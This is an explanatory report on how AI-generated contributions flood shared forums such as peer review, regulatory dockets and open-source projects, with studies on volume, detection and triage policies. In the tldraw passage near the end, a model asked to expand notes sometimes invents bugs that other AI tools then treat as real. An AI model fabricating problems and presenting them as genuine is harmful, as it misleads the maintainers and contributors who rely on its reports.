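# Protecting human deliberation in shared forums from floods of automated contributions

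## Why shared forums fail when writing costs less than reading

A deliberation channel is a place where people submit arguments, evidence or work for other people to read and weigh before a decision. Scientific journals, technical standards bodies, government consultations and open-source software projects all use them. Most accept submissions from almost anyone, and many depend on readers who are volunteers or have other duties. A flood is more submissions than those readers can read carefully, whatever their quality. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, have made floods much easier to cause. One person can generate a competent-looking paper, comment or bug report in minutes, but someone else may still need half an hour or half a day to judge it.

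### Five kinds of forum

Standards bodies write the technical rules that let products from different makers work together. In the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's protocols, anyone with an email address can join a working group's mailing list, comment on drafts and propose text. The other participants read the messages, and the group's chairs judge when the discussion has reached rough consensus. The chairs do not count votes, so a single sound objection can, if somebody reads it, outweigh many messages of support.

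In peer review, researchers send manuscripts to a journal or conference. An editor rejects some immediately and sends the rest to a few experts in the field, who are usually unpaid. Their reports guide the decision to publish, revise or reject.

A regulatory docket is the public file in which an agency collects comments on a proposed rule. In the United States, companies, advocacy groups and private citizens can all comment. Agency staff read the comments, and the agency must respond to the significant points when it issues the final rule. Since long before AI, advocacy groups have also run mass comment campaigns, which send an agency many identical or similar comments.

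Software projects keep issue trackers, where users report bugs and ask for changes. A contributor can also send a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. A maintainer reads the proposal and has the authority to accept or reject it. Reports of security holes often go to a smaller private list so that attackers do not learn of a hole before the fix is ready.

Preprint servers such as arXiv publish papers before peer review. Moderators check that each uploaded paper is on topic and looks like scholarship, then decide whether to post it and under which subject. They leave readers to judge whether its claims are right.

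### What effort used to do

Writing for any of these forums took work, which limited the number of submissions and gave readers a rough idea of how serious the writer was. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post by the code-hosting company GitHub, describes how newcomers to open-source mailing lists once had to subscribe, learn the customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This process didn't guarantee quality, but most people who got through it had engaged with the project. It also kept people out, so many projects spent years lowering the barrier.

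Economists call this second effect a costly signal, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. A signal is informative when people who have a hidden quality can send it more easily than people who lack it. Then only the first group finds it worth the trouble, and a reader can infer the quality from the signal. A bug report with exact steps for reproducing the fault used to fit this description fairly well. Someone who had hit the bug could write the steps down in a few minutes, whereas someone inventing a bug had to work hard to make them plausible. When a model writes both reports, they take nearly the same effort to produce, so the reader can infer very little.

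The best measurements of this loss come from hiring. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers bid with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, scored how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before LLMs spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether hired workers would complete the job.

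*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) followed the same marketplace through the launch of its built-in AI letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so people who still tailored their own letters lost the benefit of doing so. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which favours those who already have a record. The study found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion during the months it covered. The large losses that Galdin and Silbert report, with employers hiring the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often, come from a simulation of a market with no written signals. Employers in a marketplace can also use star ratings, whereas people reading a stranger's comment on a docket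 have no such record to consult.

Science shows a similar pattern, though the evidence on causes is weaker. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covered 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had LLM help. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without such help, but a lower chance for papers written with it. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The detection method is imperfect and the researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect, but an editor who used good prose as a first filter would have been misled.

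The same study found that authors' output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the archive, after they began to use LLMs. The largest gains went to researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are more likely to be writing in a second language. Some of the effort that used to limit submissions was therefore an extra burden on people who aren't native English speakers. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely on the author's pedigree and institution instead, which would undo these researchers' gains.

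*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses a mathematical model of peer review to show how easier writing can harm a forum when the quality of submissions is hidden. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, or how ambitious it looks. Ambitious work takes more effort to produce, which discourages weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand more and more scope to tell them apart. Reviewers must check that extra scope, and eventually the checking takes more time than any fixed amount set aside for it. The editor then treats good and weak work more alike, so the average value of an hour's reviewing drops, and reviewers, who volunteer according to that value, may offer fewer hours. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce the amount of verified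 knowledge and could increase it. Because the harm depends on hidden quality, many defences try to get information about a submission before anyone reads it in full.

Some evidence suggests less upheaval than this. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued through 2022. The study covers papers that reached an archive, so it cannot show how many hours editors and reviewers spent on manuscripts they rejected. A forum's published papers could look the same even if its readers were working much harder.

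### A week with 40 reading hours

Suppose a group has 40 hours a week for reading. If it receives 60 genuine submissions and each takes 30 minutes to assess, the work takes 30 hours and leaves ten to spare.

Now add 200 poor submissions, each of which takes ten minutes to recognise and reject. Rejecting them uses a little over 33 hours. What remains is 400 minutes, enough for 13 genuine submissions, and 47 go unread. In general,

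genuine items read = (reading time − poor items × time to reject one) ÷ time to read one genuine item,

up to the number that arrived. This assumes that the group clears out the poor items first. If it takes everything in order of arrival, it gets through about 38 of the 60, and the other 22 join a queue that grows each week.

If the time for a rejection falls to one minute, the 200 poor items take three hours and twenty minutes, and the group can read all 60 genuine items with time left over. If each rejection takes more than three minutes, some genuine items go unread. The number of poor items matters less than how long each one takes to dismiss. AI-written text causes particular trouble because a fluent report with a plausible structure takes longer to recognise as poor than an obviously careless one.

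If the poor items were replaced with 100 sound ones, the group would have 160 submissions at 30 minutes each, or 80 hours of work, and could read half of them. A quality filter would not reduce the work, because every item would pass it. The group could find more readers, merge duplicates, read only the most important items, or make each item quicker to read. Halving the reading time to 15 minutes per item would bring the work back to the 40 hours the group has.

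The example understates the problem by holding the 30 minutes fixed, because real readers skim when they are under pressure. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a scientific venue where reviewers' judgments get noisier as the number of papers per reviewer rises, a relationship taken from review data at a machine-learning conference. A forum can therefore mark every item as read and appear to keep up with a flood while its decisions get worse.

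### Bad floods and good floods

Participants call the first kind of excess "slop", meaning low-effort machine-written material. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) adopt a definition in which slop looks competent on the surface, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and is easy to mass-produce. Even a contributor who sincerely wants to help can send it.

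The security list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has had both kinds of flood in about two years. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the list's reports, wrote that it used to get two or three a week. That rose to around ten a week, and he attributed the whole increase to slop. From the start of 2026 the list got five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicate reports every day, from people who had found the same bug with similar tools, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May 2026, when most of the reports it received were correct.

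Other projects have seen the same change. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose reward scheme had closed because of bogus reports, asked fellow maintainers in an admittedly unscientific poll whether their reports had also become more numerous and better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) lists more than two dozen projects whose maintainers said yes, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark. People with something to report are likely to be the ones who answer such a poll, so it is weak evidence of how common the change is.

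The distinction matters for every defence. A check that quickly rejects fabricated reports would have helped the kernel team when its list received ten reports a week, but would do little for it now. A project that recruits more readers to handle a flood of bad submissions uses scarce people for work that a form or an automatic test could do. In practice, floods contain both good and bad submissions, and even a correct submission can be trivial, already known, or five times longer than it needs to be.

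### Reviewer attention as a commons

A forum's own contributors cause floods, even though floods hurt everyone who uses it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) explains this with the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of a shared pasture. Each herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so it makes sense for each herder to add animals even though together they ruin the pasture. In software, the shared resource is reviewer capacity, meaning the time and expertise available to assess contributions. The contributor gets the credit for a pull request, while the maintainer has to check it.

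The work of reviewing one submission is easy to underestimate. Kyverno, an open-source tool for enforcing rules on cloud systems, once received 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), somebody had to read and understand each one, check it for correctness and security, and think about who would maintain the code later. Every thoughtful contributor further back in the queue waited longer as a result.

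The commons account rests partly on the earlier study of slop, in which the same three authors coded 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. One poster described a team that received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. The researchers found the discussions by searching for "ai slop", so the posts show how annoyed developers describe the problem but not how widespread it is. The imbalance of incentives does not depend on those posts, though, and also appears in peer review. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) points out that publishing brings tenure and promotion whereas reviewing brings almost nothing. Industry figures that Achim cites show the share of accepted review invitations falling from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years of data, so editors may have been getting roughly the same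 amount of reviewing by asking far more often.

The comparison with a pasture is imperfect. Grazing animals only take from a pasture, but good submissions are the reason a forum exists, so the aim cannot be to keep the number of submissions as low as possible. A forum also depends on volunteers, who can quit, and a project that wears out its two or three experienced maintainers may not find others.

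The herders in Hardin's story cannot solve their problem themselves, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that solved theirs by making and enforcing their own rules about who could use a resource and how. Baltes and colleagues adapt her principles to software. Projects would state what evidence a contribution must contain before anyone reviews it, ask for more when a change is risky, and restrict people who repeatedly break the rules. This approach suits an open-source project, which may refuse anyone's code, but it suits a regulatory docket much less well, because an agency that invites public comment cannot consider only comments from known and trusted people.

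Using AI to read contributions may not solve the problem, even as AI improves. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but a checker still has to work through each paper separately. Baltes and colleagues add that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person must approve any part of each one. Large savings in review time are still possible. In Achim's model, better checking tools and better early screening both increase how much a fixed body of reviewers can verify, though the size of these gains in a real forum needs to be measured.

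### What to judge a defence on

The obvious measure of a defence is the reading time it saves, but that figure has to account for the time the defence itself takes. A form that saves a maintainer ten minutes but leads to fifteen minutes of appeals loses five minutes overall. Baltes and colleagues recommend that projects record review effort, rework and the defects that review misses, both before and after a rule change, though few projects do.

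The second measure is the number of good submissions lost. A false positive is a legitimate submission or person that a defence wrongly flags or rejects. Suppose the one-minute check in the 40-hour example wrongly rejects one genuine submission in 20. The group then loses three good submissions a week, compared with 47 without the check. The fair comparison is between false positives and the good submissions that the flood was already crowding out. The result is different when the flood consists of sound material, because the same check would reject good work and still leave the group with nearly twice as much as it can read.

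The people a defence excludes need to be counted separately from the submissions it loses, since it can lose few submissions and still shut out a whole group. GitHub acknowledges that limits on pull requests can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. Rules that favour known names or long records have the same effect, and second-language writers have the most to lose from rules against AI help. Even a fixed quota per author affects some people more than others. It makes authors choose their best work, which restores some of the lost signal, but Lawford (2026) notes in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that it cannot give more room to an author who has several strong papers at once. These losses are hard to see because people who are deterred from submitting leave no rejected submissions to count.

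The last criterion is whether humans still make the judgment. A system that rejected most items before any person saw them could save a lot of time and might make few mistakes, but humans would no longer be making most of the judgments. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that science would still need accountable people even if AI became a much stronger checker, because people and institutions must answer for the claims in the shared record, and because researchers must be able to understand and contest the evidence. The argument also applies to an agency that makes binding rules, probably with more force. It is weaker for routine work such as closing a duplicate bug report, where a mistake is easy to reverse. For such work, Baltes and colleagues would let a tool act without human review once measurements in that project show that its error rate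 is acceptable.

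## How much of the traffic is automated

Most forums do not record how people produce their submissions, so researchers estimate the automated share indirectly. In software, they look for marks that AI coding tools leave. In peer review and public consultations, they run the text through a detector, a program that scores how likely a model is to have written it. Another approach compares the number of submissions with a forecast of how many would have arrived without automation. The estimates range from almost nothing to more than half, partly because "automated" can mean anything from using a model to polish a sentence to running a program that opens pull requests without supervision.

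### Traces in software projects

A coding agent is an AI tool that edits files and runs commands on its own. Many agents leave a signature, such as a line with the tool's name in each commit (a saved set of changes). *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026, with most of the adoption between March and October 2025. The count includes projects where only the maintainers used agents, so it is a poor measure of how much automated work outsiders send.

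Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted pull requests in 2,135 repositories belonging to prominent AI developers or to the AI projects of larger organisations. The share with a traceable sign of AI was zero in early 2024, 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025 and 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Between those last two quarters, the total number of pull requests more than doubled, from about 134,000 to 285,000, partly because more repositories were active. Pull requests with AI traces accounted for less than a third of that increase. The rest came from people who worked without AI or whose tools left no trace.

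These projects probably use AI more than most, and the researchers left out organisations whose pull requests showed almost no sign of it, so the 16.8% does not describe open source in general. Even for the projects in the study, the figure is a minimum, because detection misses some AI use. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found 28,154 commits by searching for its account name and 850,157 when they also searched for its signature in commit messages, so the account name alone would have missed about 97% of them. Counts also depend on where researchers look, since OpenAI's agent Codex appears mostly in pull requests and hardly at all in commits, while Claude Code shows the opposite pattern. Code that somebody copies from a chatbot usually leaves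 no trace of AI use in either place.

A trace also doesn't show whether the contribution was any good. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found that pull requests maintainers had labelled as slop were rare until mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, with most of them in a few repositories.

### Extra pull requests in 2025

The largest study of volume is *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The title compares the flood to a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with requests. The researchers first read Reddit threads, blog posts and a mentors' mailing list where practitioners discussed AI contributions. From these, they hypothesized that projects would receive more pull requests and more issues, and would merge (accept into the project) or complete a smaller share of them.

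They tested this on 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from 294 popular GitHub repositories, covering January 2023 to December 2025. Each repository had at least 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and came from a directory of projects with tasks for newcomers. The researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, so the study leaves out the most openly automated traffic.

Their forecasting method is a Bayesian structural time series. For each weekly figure, such as the number of pull requests, the model learns from 2023 and 2024 what the usual level was and how much it varied. It then projects that behaviour through 2025, with a range of uncertainty. For each week,

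estimated effect = observed value − forecast value.

The table gives the average effect over 2025 as a percentage of the forecast. One-time contributors are people who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a repository.

| Contributors | Pull requests submitted | Share of pull requests merged | Issues opened | Share of issues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | −1.06% | −8.12% | −3.40% |
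| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% | −12.40% | −8.09% |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% | +4.00% (not significant) | −10.30% |

Pull requests increased by about 520 a week, or 27,000 over the year. The increase averaged fewer than two a week per repository but was uneven. In Kibana, a tool for displaying data, the weekly average rose by 181, from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That is equivalent to about a third of the increase for the whole sample, although the two figures use different baselines.

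Almost all of the 520 extra pull requests came from people who had contributed at least twice, and only about 25 came from one-time contributors, so the increase doesn't look like a flood of strangers. But one-time contributors' pull requests became less likely to be accepted. The 18.18% fall is relative, and the study's figures imply that maintainers merged roughly two in five of these pull requests, compared with a forecast of about one in two. This was also the largest shift in the study relative to normal week-to-week variation.

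The merge rate fell more in both groups than it did overall, even though the mix of contributors barely changed. Afroz and colleagues fitted a separate model to each series, so the results don't have to be consistent with each other, but the mismatch suggests that the percentages are less precise than their decimal places imply.

The results for issues are weaker still. The number of issues fell, contrary to the hypothesis, before rising sharply near the end of 2025. The researchers suggest that agents able to scan code and write bug reports arrived later than coding assistants. They also ran a placebo test, moving the assumed date of the change to January 2024 to check whether the model still showed an effect. It showed none for pull requests, which supports those results, but it did show one for issues, so the way people used issue trackers was already changing before 2025.

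### Why the forecast cannot single out AI

The model measures the difference between 2025 and a continuation of the two previous years. If GitHub had gained many new users in January 2025 because universities began to require it for coursework, their pull requests would have raised the results in the same way as AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of user growth, a researcher would need similar projects that AI had not reached. Afroz and colleagues had no such comparison group and could not see which contributors used AI. They chose 2025 because practitioners' complaints converged in that year, and they acknowledge that platform growth or wider changes in participation could explain some of the difference.

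In 2025, GitHub introduced an AI tool that reviews pull requests. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used the launch as a natural experiment. Pull requests to projects that adopted the tool rose sharply at first. Contributions from people later declined, while the increase in those from bots persisted. Some of that year's extra volume may therefore have come from projects using AI to review contributions, rather than from outsiders using AI to write them.

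Merge rates may also have fallen because maintainers who had seen a lot of slop became stricter with newcomers. Some told Afroz and colleagues that they closed anything that looked AI-generated. A project that did this would merge a smaller share of newcomers' work even if the quality of that work had stayed the same. The data cannot separate this effect from a change in what people sent.

Timing also affects the 6.8% estimate. If most projects adopted agents between March and October, the early weeks of 2025 dilute the average. The data also stop in December 2025, before the rise from 3% to nearly 17% that Bodkin and colleagues measured in the share of pull requests traceable to AI. The estimate reflects how unusual 2025 was, and the figure for 2026 could be much higher.

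### Machine-written reviews at a conference

Some peer reviewers, as well as some authors, now use AI to generate their text. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its submissions and reviews online, where anyone can examine them. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was suspicious of reviews he had received, offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews for AI-generated text. Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors, took up the offer.

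Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*, gives the total as 75,800 reviews. The submitted papers were less automated. 61% were mostly human-written, and 9% had AI text in more than half of their content, though the conference had rejected and removed some fully generated papers before the scan. ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

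Pangram's detector places each review in one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly, moderately or heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated. To test it, the company ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes unaided human writing for a model's, although the company has a commercial interest in the result. The test cannot show whether the detector can distinguish a review that a model invented from one that a person drafted and a model rewrote, because the 2022 reviews included neither kind.

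The share of reviews counted as AI-generated depends heavily on how a detector separates them from human reviews that a model has polished. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that considers a review's ideas as well as its wording. It asks several models to review the same paper and measures how closely their claims match those in the review being tested. Models' points tend to overlap more than people's do, and a person's points remain recognisable after a model has polished the prose. On about 600 papers from ICLR 2026, Pangram's method classed 24% of reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by a model. Sem-Detect classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined.

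Nobody knows how much models contributed to these reviews, and the newer method has known errors. In tests it caught 91% of generated reviews when they came from models in its training data, but only about two-thirds when they came from unfamiliar models, so its 5% estimate is probably too low. Correcting for that error would raise it to around 8%, still far below 24%. The method also labelled about a third of purely human reviews as refined, so its 61% estimate is probably too high. A reasonable estimate is that models were used in around half of the reviews and supplied the judgments in roughly 5% to 25%.

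The trend was the same in earlier years. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and found that the share of ICLR reviews the detector flagged as AI-generated rose each year from 2022 to 2025. The detector scored perfectly on 320 reviews, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because it had been trained on those reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) compares several such studies and lists shares of about 20% at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025.

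A machine-written review removes some of the human reading that the conference organizers expected, though it doesn't increase the number of submitted papers. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. A fifth of the reviews could therefore affect which papers are accepted and give authors and senior reviewers more to read.

### Submissions and reviews at a journal

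Journals normally keep rejected papers private, so an account from *Organization Science*, a management journal, is unusually useful. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to the journal from January 2021 to February 2026, and 10,389 reviews. They used Pangram's detector to score each paper's abstract from 0% to 100% AI. They also checked a sample of full manuscripts and found that a high score in the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout.

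Submissions in 2024 and 2025, excluding December of each year, were 42% higher than in 2022 and 2023. The earlier period includes a year in which ChatGPT was available. The number of abstracts scoring below 15% fell while the number in every higher band grew, and by February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing. The researchers conclude from this that AI accounts for nearly all the growth. The bands alone cannot establish that, because a regular author who starts to edit with AI moves into a higher band without submitting more papers.

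Better evidence comes from a comparison of business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began to rank schools by their publications in a short list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools whose output in those journals rose strongly after the ranking appeared, and matched them with 48 schools that had published similar amounts beforehand. After ChatGPT's release, each school in the first group sent about 0.1 more papers a month than expected from its match, or a little over one a year. Papers with little or no AI writing did not increase, so the growth came from the higher bands. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong shrank the effect by a third and weakened the statistical evidence. The researchers call their measure of incentives noisy, but the result suggests that AI produces more submissions where careers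 depend on publication counts.

Most of the additional papers did not reach reviewers. Editors rejected 70% of papers scoring above 70% for AI use without review, compared with 44% of those scoring below 15%. They invited revisions for 3.2% of the high-scoring papers and 11.9% of the low-scoring ones. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The gap may therefore exist because authors who rely more on AI write weaker papers anyway, not because AI made their papers worse.

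The journal's editors still had to read these manuscripts. The journal kept most editors' individual workloads from rising by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors handled more than 250 manuscripts a year. These figures show the work a flood creates more directly than the share of AI text does.

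Over 30% of the journal's recent reviews also contained some AI writing. After controlling for both the paper and the reviewer, the researchers found that reviews with greater AI use focused more on theory and less on data. They found little evidence that these reviews changed which papers editors rejected, perhaps because editors gave them less weight. The figures for the journal and for ICLR both come from the same company's detector, so an error in it would affect both.

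### Two quiet dockets

The evidence from regulatory dockets is much thinner. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* covers two proceedings at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), one on replacing older telephone networks with internet-based ones and the other on satellite licensing. The institute ran all 144 comments through Pangram's detector, which classed 131 (91%) as fully human-written and two as fully AI-generated.

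The other 11 comments contained some AI text. In a filing by the satellite operator Embratel, the opening sections on foreign ownership and financial guarantees scored close to zero, while later sections on technical reporting rules mostly scored above 50%. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the main arguments themselves and used AI for the more routine parts. The institute discloses in the first line of its own post that a model wrote it.

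Two comments out of 144 is 1.4%. Even if the comments were a random sample of all FCC filings, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. They were not a random sample. Both proceedings dealt with specialised subjects and drew comments mainly from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which already employ people to write them. By contrast, the FCC's proceedings on net neutrality, or whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally, drew millions of comments. The scan is reasonable evidence that AI had not flooded these two technical proceedings, but it provides almost no evidence about how much AI is used in contested ones.

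A detector would also miss a mass comment campaign built on a letter that a person wrote, because every copy would count as human-written.

### Where floods gather

Forums generally get the most automated traffic when a submission brings its sender some benefit apart from the decision itself. On GitHub, practitioners told Afroz and colleagues that people collect accepted pull requests to improve their CVs, and that cash rewards for bug reports attract bogus ones. Business schools that count publications sent *Organization Science* more AI-written papers than similar schools did. In dockets, the benefit is appearing to have wide public support, which matters in a fight over a popular or costly rule but very little in a technical proceeding with 61 comments. In one fight over such a rule, campaigners used AI to help produce comments against proposed air-quality rules in Southern California.

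Reviewers who use a model to write their reports have a different motive. They gain little from a report, but they have promised to write one, and a model can save them hours. Automation can therefore spread through work people want to get done with, as well as work that earns a reward.

An average across forums is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. A small, little-known project with no bounty may receive almost no automated contributions while a well-known one receives several a day. The gap is also likely to change quickly, since a new reward or a public dispute can flood a forum that was quiet the month before. None of these studies covers the mailing lists of standards bodies, where participants can gain professional standing and rules that favour their employers.

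## Triage of issues and code submissions

Triage means deciding, before full review, which submissions get human attention and in what order. Open-source projects did this long before AI, and most of it happens on GitHub, where anyone can study it. Projects usually start with the checks that take the least effort, so that maintainers spend their time on submissions that have passed them.

### From automatic checks to full review

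When a pull request arrives, a server builds the software with the proposed change and runs the project's tests. A bot can also check whether the sender filled in the project's template, named the issue the change addresses and attached proof of testing. On refined-github, a browser extension, a bot closes pull requests that lack such proof and asks for a screenshot or video. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, requires outsiders to refer to an approved issue assigned to them. If they don't, a bot closes the pull request, tells them what is missing and reopens it once they fix it. A similar check can confirm that bug reports include the software version and the steps to reproduce the fault.

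Automatic checks use computing time, which can also run short. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) gives an example from Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data that Lamb helps maintain. On some days that autumn, tests waited more than seven hours to start. The project moved the tests to contributors' copies of the code, where they use the contributors' allowance of computing time, and the wait fell to minutes.

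Next, somebody looks for duplicates: another report of the same fault, another pull request that fixes it, or a fix already in the code. Maintainers sometimes take the useful part of a duplicate and include it in a change of their own.

The quick human check takes a few minutes and needs someone who knows the project. That person decides whether the problem exists, whether the project wants it solved, and whether the change is small enough to review. Many poor submissions fail at this stage even though they build and pass the tests. For example, a code scanner may raise a false alarm, leading a contributor to "fix" a fault that can never occur in practice.

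In full review, a maintainer reads the code closely, asks questions and requests changes, often over several rounds. One DataFusion pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the project merged it. In another case, several contributors each sent a patch for a different kind of nested query. Each patch handled its own case but introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped taking these patches and began work on a general design, a decision that required someone to consider the patches together.

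An extra step saves time overall when

share of items it removes × later time saved per removed item > time it takes per item.

If a two-minute check removes half of all submissions, and each of those would have needed 30 minutes of review, it saves an average of 15 minutes of review per submission. If it removes only one in 50, it saves an average of 0.6 minutes, which is less than the check takes. Filtering therefore helps much less when most submissions are sound, and the order in which people read them matters more.

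DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he used to give newcomers priority because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. Longstanding contributors then waited weeks for a reply. He now favours pull requests from people who use the software, previous contributors, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, as well as those that other contributors have approved. He concedes that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for anyone without a record, though he expects motivated people to find a way. If the queue keeps growing, however, some newcomers may never get a review.

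### Closing first at tldraw

A pull request normally stays open until somebody decides what to do with it. In some projects, a bot instead closes every pull request from an outsider, and it stays closed unless a maintainer or an automatic check reopens it. The best-known case is tldraw, a company that makes drawing software for websites and publishes the source code. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, announced on 15 January 2026 that it would begin closing outside pull requests automatically. According to Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests*, his announcement described an open pull request as a commitment from the maintainers. Closing pull requests by default removes that commitment, so maintainers can ignore a submission without leaving its sender waiting.

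In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) explains why ordinary triage had failed. The bad pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and his team had begun to merge some of them. The senders' behaviour made him suspicious. They almost always ignored the template, abandoned large changes because they had not signed the contributor agreement, and had dozens of pull requests open across dozens of other projects.

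Then Ruiz found that he was causing part of the problem. He had written a command that told an AI model to turn his hurried notes into full bug reports. When a note was too vague, the model sometimes invented a bug or proposed a useless solution. Outsiders' AI tools treated these reports as accurate and wrote code to match. Previously, his careless reports had looked careless, so nobody had put work into them. Now nobody was reading the reports to decide whether they made sense, which Ruiz could do but most outsiders could not.

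Ruiz's own team produces AI-written code, and he did not object to it. He argued that when code is easy to write and bad work is hard to tell from good, an outsider's code is probably worth less than nothing to the project, because a maintainer who understands the problem can generate it just as easily. This argument is strongest for well-specified changes to a company's own product and weaker for a fault that appears only on unusual hardware, where the outsider may be the only person able to test the fix.

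Ruiz called tldraw's rule against outside pull requests temporary, to last until GitHub offered better controls. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) describes a setting, added in February 2026, that lets a project accept pull requests only from approved collaborators. tldraw has still kept its rule. Latent Space reports that Ruiz reaffirmed it after five months, citing security and a way of working that relies more on discussion and on AI agents. tldraw's *Contributing* page now tells outsiders that the project does not accept their contributions, but that they may open an issue and link to example code. After discussing the idea, the team may write the code itself. Flue, a framework for building AI agents, automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion.

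Closing submissions before reviewing them takes maintainers almost no time, but it shuts out good work along with bad. LangChain's version does less harm because the sender learns how to get the pull request reopened, though honest contributors still have to do extra work. In *automatic closure of PRs* (2025), on the developers' mailing list for the mapping program QGIS, a contributor complained that he would needlessly have to ask for his work to be reopened.

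Such rules can also exclude people the project wants to keep. The maintainers of Joplin, a note-taking app, announced in *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* that they would close newcomers' pull requests without review, and someone who had contributed for a year asked whether he could continue. Seamly, which makes software for clothing patterns, had restricted pull requests to its own team. In the forum thread *Gatekeeping by limiting pull request submission*, a newcomer who had sent two pull requests a few days earlier wrote that it was hard not to find the community unwelcoming. The maintainers reversed the setting after this complaint, but people who leave without complaining give a project no such chance to correct itself.

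### 1,786 pull requests labelled as slop

Raskin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what maintainers reject. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop", "ai spam" or "rejected ai", which maintainers often add when they close a pull request. The search covered pull requests up to the end of July 2026 and found 1,959. One researcher checked them all by hand and removed 173, some because "slop" meant something else in that project. The remaining 1,786 came from 76 repositories.

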